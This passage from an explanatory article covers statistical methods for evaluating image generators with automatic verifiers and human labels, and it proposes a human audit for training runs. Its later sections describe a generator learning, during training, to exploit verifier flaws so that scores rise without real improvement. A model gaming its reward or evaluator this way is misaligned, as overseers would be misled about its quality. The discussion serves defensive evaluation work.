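Developers testing a finished generator often want a single number, such as the share of its images that people would accept. A verifier can score so many images that chance hardly affects its average, but the average can still be wrong. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) points out that a verifier that agrees with people on 90% of outputs can be off by up to 10 percentage points in either direction. If people accept 80% of the images, its estimate could be anywhere from 70% to 90%.

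Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the average with a small set of human labels:

estimate = verifier's mean on many images + mean of (human verdict − verifier's verdict) on a few

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of 100,000 images. People then label another 500 and accept 82% of them, while the verifier accepts 83% of the same 500. The verifier's rate is one point too high on those images, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 is 79%. The human labels alone would have given 82%. That is probably too high, because the verifier accepted a larger share of the 500 images than of the 100,000, which suggests that the smaller sample was a little easier. The method gives valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the verifier works.

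How many labels this saves depends on the variance of the correction. Suppose that people accept 80% of the images and the verifier agrees with them on 90%, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections each making up 5% of all images. Suppose also that verifier scores are unlimited, so that only the human-labelled sample adds uncertainty. The two variances per label are:

human verdict alone: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

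human verdict minus verifier's verdict: 0.05 × 1² + 0.05 × (−1)² = 0.10

The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so the corrected estimate needs about 63% (0.10 / 0.16) as many human labels as an estimate that uses human labels alone.

*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by letting the data decide how much weight the verifier deserves. Its estimate of an average can be written as

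estimate = human mean on the few + λ × (verifier's mean on the many − verifier's mean on the few)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain method, and λ = 0 ignores the verifier. When verifier scores are unlimited, the best λ is the covariance of the two verdicts divided by the variance of the verifier's verdict. Here each verdict is "right" on 80% of images, and both are "right" on 75%, so the covariance is 0.75 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.11 and λ is 0.11 / 0.16 = 0.69. The share of labels still needed is 1 minus the squared correlation, or 1 − 0.69², about 53%. To estimate the pass rate to within two percentage points, a developer would need about 1,540 labels with people alone, 960 with the plain method and 810 with the tuned one.

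The same 90% agreement is worth much less when nearly all the images are right:

| Images that people accept | Labels needed, plain | Labels needed, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 36% |
| 80% | 63% | 53% |
| 90% | 111% | 80% |
| 95% | 211% | About 100% |

In the last two rows, the plain method needs more human labels than using human ratings alone, a problem that *PPI++* was designed to avoid. If only 5% of the images are wrong and the verifier makes mistakes on 10%, correcting the verifier takes more labels than having people count the failures directly.

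Real judges can save fewer human labels than the judge in the worked example. With unlimited scores from a judge that made errors as often as Gemini-2.5-Pro did in the UniGenBench++ study, the plain method would still need 97% of the human labels and the tuned method 72%.

### Why a weak judge saves so little

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on these savings. If the judge agrees with people at least 50% of the time, but no more often than outputs are right, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's is at most one half. The tuned method then needs at least half as many human labels as an evaluation without the judge, however many automatic scores the developer collects. They also proved that for yes-or-no verdicts, no other unbiased method using the same random samples can do better.

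The limit mostly affects tests of the newest models. On yes-or-no questions, a judge's agreement rate is its own accuracy, so the limit applies to any judge that is no more accurate than the model it is testing. For images, it applies to any verifier that agrees with people no more often than the images are right, which is the agreement it would get by accepting everything. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was such a verifier in the UniGenBench++ study, where its error rates imply a saving of only about 4%.

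A judge can come close to the limit if its mistakes are all of one kind. Suppose 99% of images are right, and the judge rejects every wrong image along with an equal number of right ones. It agrees with people on 99% of images, and the tuned method needs 51% of the labels. If the judge makes both kinds of mistake, the saving is smaller.

In practice, Dorner and colleagues usually found that a judge less than doubled the value of the human labels. They tested judges on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, and on MT-Bench, in which experts choose between two chatbots' answers. With yes-or-no verdicts, the value more than doubled only when the best models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped, but the value still didn't double when the judge was weaker than the model under test.

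The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than the task. This matters for images, because counting four giraffes is easier than drawing them. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the tested model, the possible gain rises from twofold to fourfold. The worked example above meets that condition, but its gain is only 1.9-fold.

In the 2025 audit, GenEval's score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was 17.7 points below the 93.1% from human raters, so GenEval and the raters must have disagreed on at least 17.7% of the pictures. A rule that accepted every picture would have agreed with the raters more often, on 93.1% of them. Even if GenEval rejected every picture that the raters rejected, its scores could save at most 23% of the human labels in a test of that generator.

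### A test for replacing a rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human rater, which is a different question from whether it can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate an average. The procedure needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time. For each image, it checks whether the model or the excluded rater agrees better with the remaining raters, and a tie counts in favour of both. Suppose there are 100 images. The model does better on 12, the excluded rater does better on 18, and they tie on 70. The model is then at least as good on 82% of the images and the rater on 88%. The model wins against this rater if

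model's share > rater's share − ε

by more than chance would explain. The margin ε allows for the fact that the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The procedure then repeats the comparison for every rater, adjusts for the number of comparisons, and passes the model if it wins against at least half the raters.

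The margin can decide the result. With expert raters, the model's 82% in the example has to exceed 68% (88% − 20%), and it clearly does. With crowdworkers it has to exceed 78%, and a lead of four points on 100 images could easily be chance. The model did worse than the excluded rater on this sample, so a pass means only that it is good enough to use given its lower cost, not that it is as good as a person.

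Calderon and colleagues tried six language models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one form of instructions, but success varied widely between parts of the same task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. On that dataset, Gemini-1.5-Pro won against all six raters and GPT-4o won against none. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test for each domain. An image verifier might need separate tests for counts, rendered text and position.

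The test can be too easy when most items have the same label. In one part of a dataset on summaries, people gave the top score to 89% of the items, and the weakest-looking model passed because it gave the top score just as often. An image verifier that accepted everything could also pass if most of the images were good. Calderon and colleagues correct for this by weighting each item by the inverse of its label's frequency. If 90 of 100 images are right, each right image gets a weight of 1.1 and each wrong one a weight of 10, so the two groups count equally.

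The test also assumes that the raters are worth imitating. When they disagree a lot, a model will rarely pass, and the cause may be vague instructions or a subjective question rather than a weak model. For offensive content, Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to minority opinions, which the majority tends to outvote in the ordinary version of the test.

### Why training breaks these guarantees

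All these methods compare a verifier with people on a random sample from a fixed source. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) states that prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled items to be independent draws from the same source, and the verifier to be independent of the data. Training the generator against the verifier changes the source, so labels collected before training describe images that the generator may no longer produce.

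A numerical example shows the size of the problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects a judge's score with its measured error rates. In the simplest case,

corrected pass rate = (score − b) / (a − b)

where a is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts and b the share of wrong ones. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, a score of 74% corresponds to a true pass rate of 80%. The correction still works if the pass rate changes, as long as the two error rates stay the same. Now suppose training teaches the generator to make mistakes that the verifier misses, so that b rises to 0.5 while the true pass rate stays at 80%. The score becomes 82%, and the old error rates turn it into 90%. The developer would report a ten-point improvement that didn't happen.

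If people label a new random sample of the trained generator's images, prediction-powered inference gives a valid estimate for that generator. It may save few labels, because the verifier's verdicts probably correlate less with people's after training. Dorner and colleagues' bound limits how many labels a developer can save on such a test. It doesn't show whether the verifier is safe to train against, because a verifier could save many labels before training and still have a flaw that the generator learns to exploit.

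The alternative annotator test has the same gap. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that the verifier always accepts. A sample of 100 images has only about a 10% chance of including a flawed one, and a single flawed image would hardly affect the result. The verifier would pass the test, but training could then make the flaw common.

### An audit for a training run

An audit during training has to look for new mistakes as well as estimate an average. The following design is an untested suggestion based on these results and on ordinary sampling error.

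Before training, people label images from the untuned generator, and developers run the alternative annotator test on the verifier separately for each skill. Developers can use these labels to adjust the verifier, but they need new ones to test it afterwards. For each later audit, they generate images with the current generator, using prompts outside the training set and the same settings users will have. Ban and colleagues trained on images of 512 by 512 pixels made in 10 drawing steps, but their finished model used 50 steps at 1,024 by 1,024. An audit of the training images alone could miss faults that appear only at the final settings.

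Each audit has four parts:

| Sample | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted images, chosen at random | 200 | How many acceptances are wrong |
| Highest-scoring image for a prompt | 50 | What training is currently favouring |
| Rejected images, chosen at random | 100 | How many rejections are wrong |
| Pairs of images from the current and original models | 200 pairs | Losses that the verifier doesn't check |

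Accepted images get the largest share of human labels because training reinforces them, but they can be rare on hard prompts. If the verifier accepts 14% of images, a random sample of 300 contains only about 42 accepted ones. If 32% of accepted images are correct, the margin of error on that share is 14 points with 42 images and 6 points with 200.

Oversampling distorts the overall pass rate unless the developer weights the groups by their real sizes. Suppose people accept 64 of the 200 accepted images and 1 of the 100 rejected ones. The raw share is 65 / 300, or 22%. The correct estimate is

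0.14 × 64/200 + 0.86 × 1/100 = 5.3%

This calculation excludes the 50 highest-scoring images because they aren't a random sample. They are used to catch a fault, such as garbled lettering or oversaturated colours, before it spreads to most of the images.

Three raters judge whether each image meets the requirement and whether its objects are well formed, as in the GenEval audit, without seeing the verifier's result. For each pair, they choose the better image without knowing which model made it. If the raters show no preference across two hundred pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the comparison can detect a large loss of quality but not a small one.

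At 20 seconds per image and 30 seconds per pair, one audit takes about 11 hours of rating. Auditing every 30 steps of a 150-step run, as often as Ban and colleagues evaluated their checkpoints, would take 54 hours and cost about $810 at the wage assumed earlier. That is nearly as much as scoring the entire run with the small model would cost, but less than 1% of the cost of having people answer the checklist.

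A developer should repeat the audit ahead of schedule after changing the verifier, its instructions, the kinds of prompts or the drawing settings, or if the reward keeps rising while a second verifier from another model family shows no improvement. The developer should stop training and investigate if the share of accepted images that are wrong rises by more than chance would explain, such as from 10% to about 17% with 200 accepted images in each audit. If the rise is smaller, the developer should collect more human labels before concluding that the verifier is still reliable. Even a fault that never appears in 200 accepted images could affect up to about 1.5% of all accepted images, and further training could make it more common.
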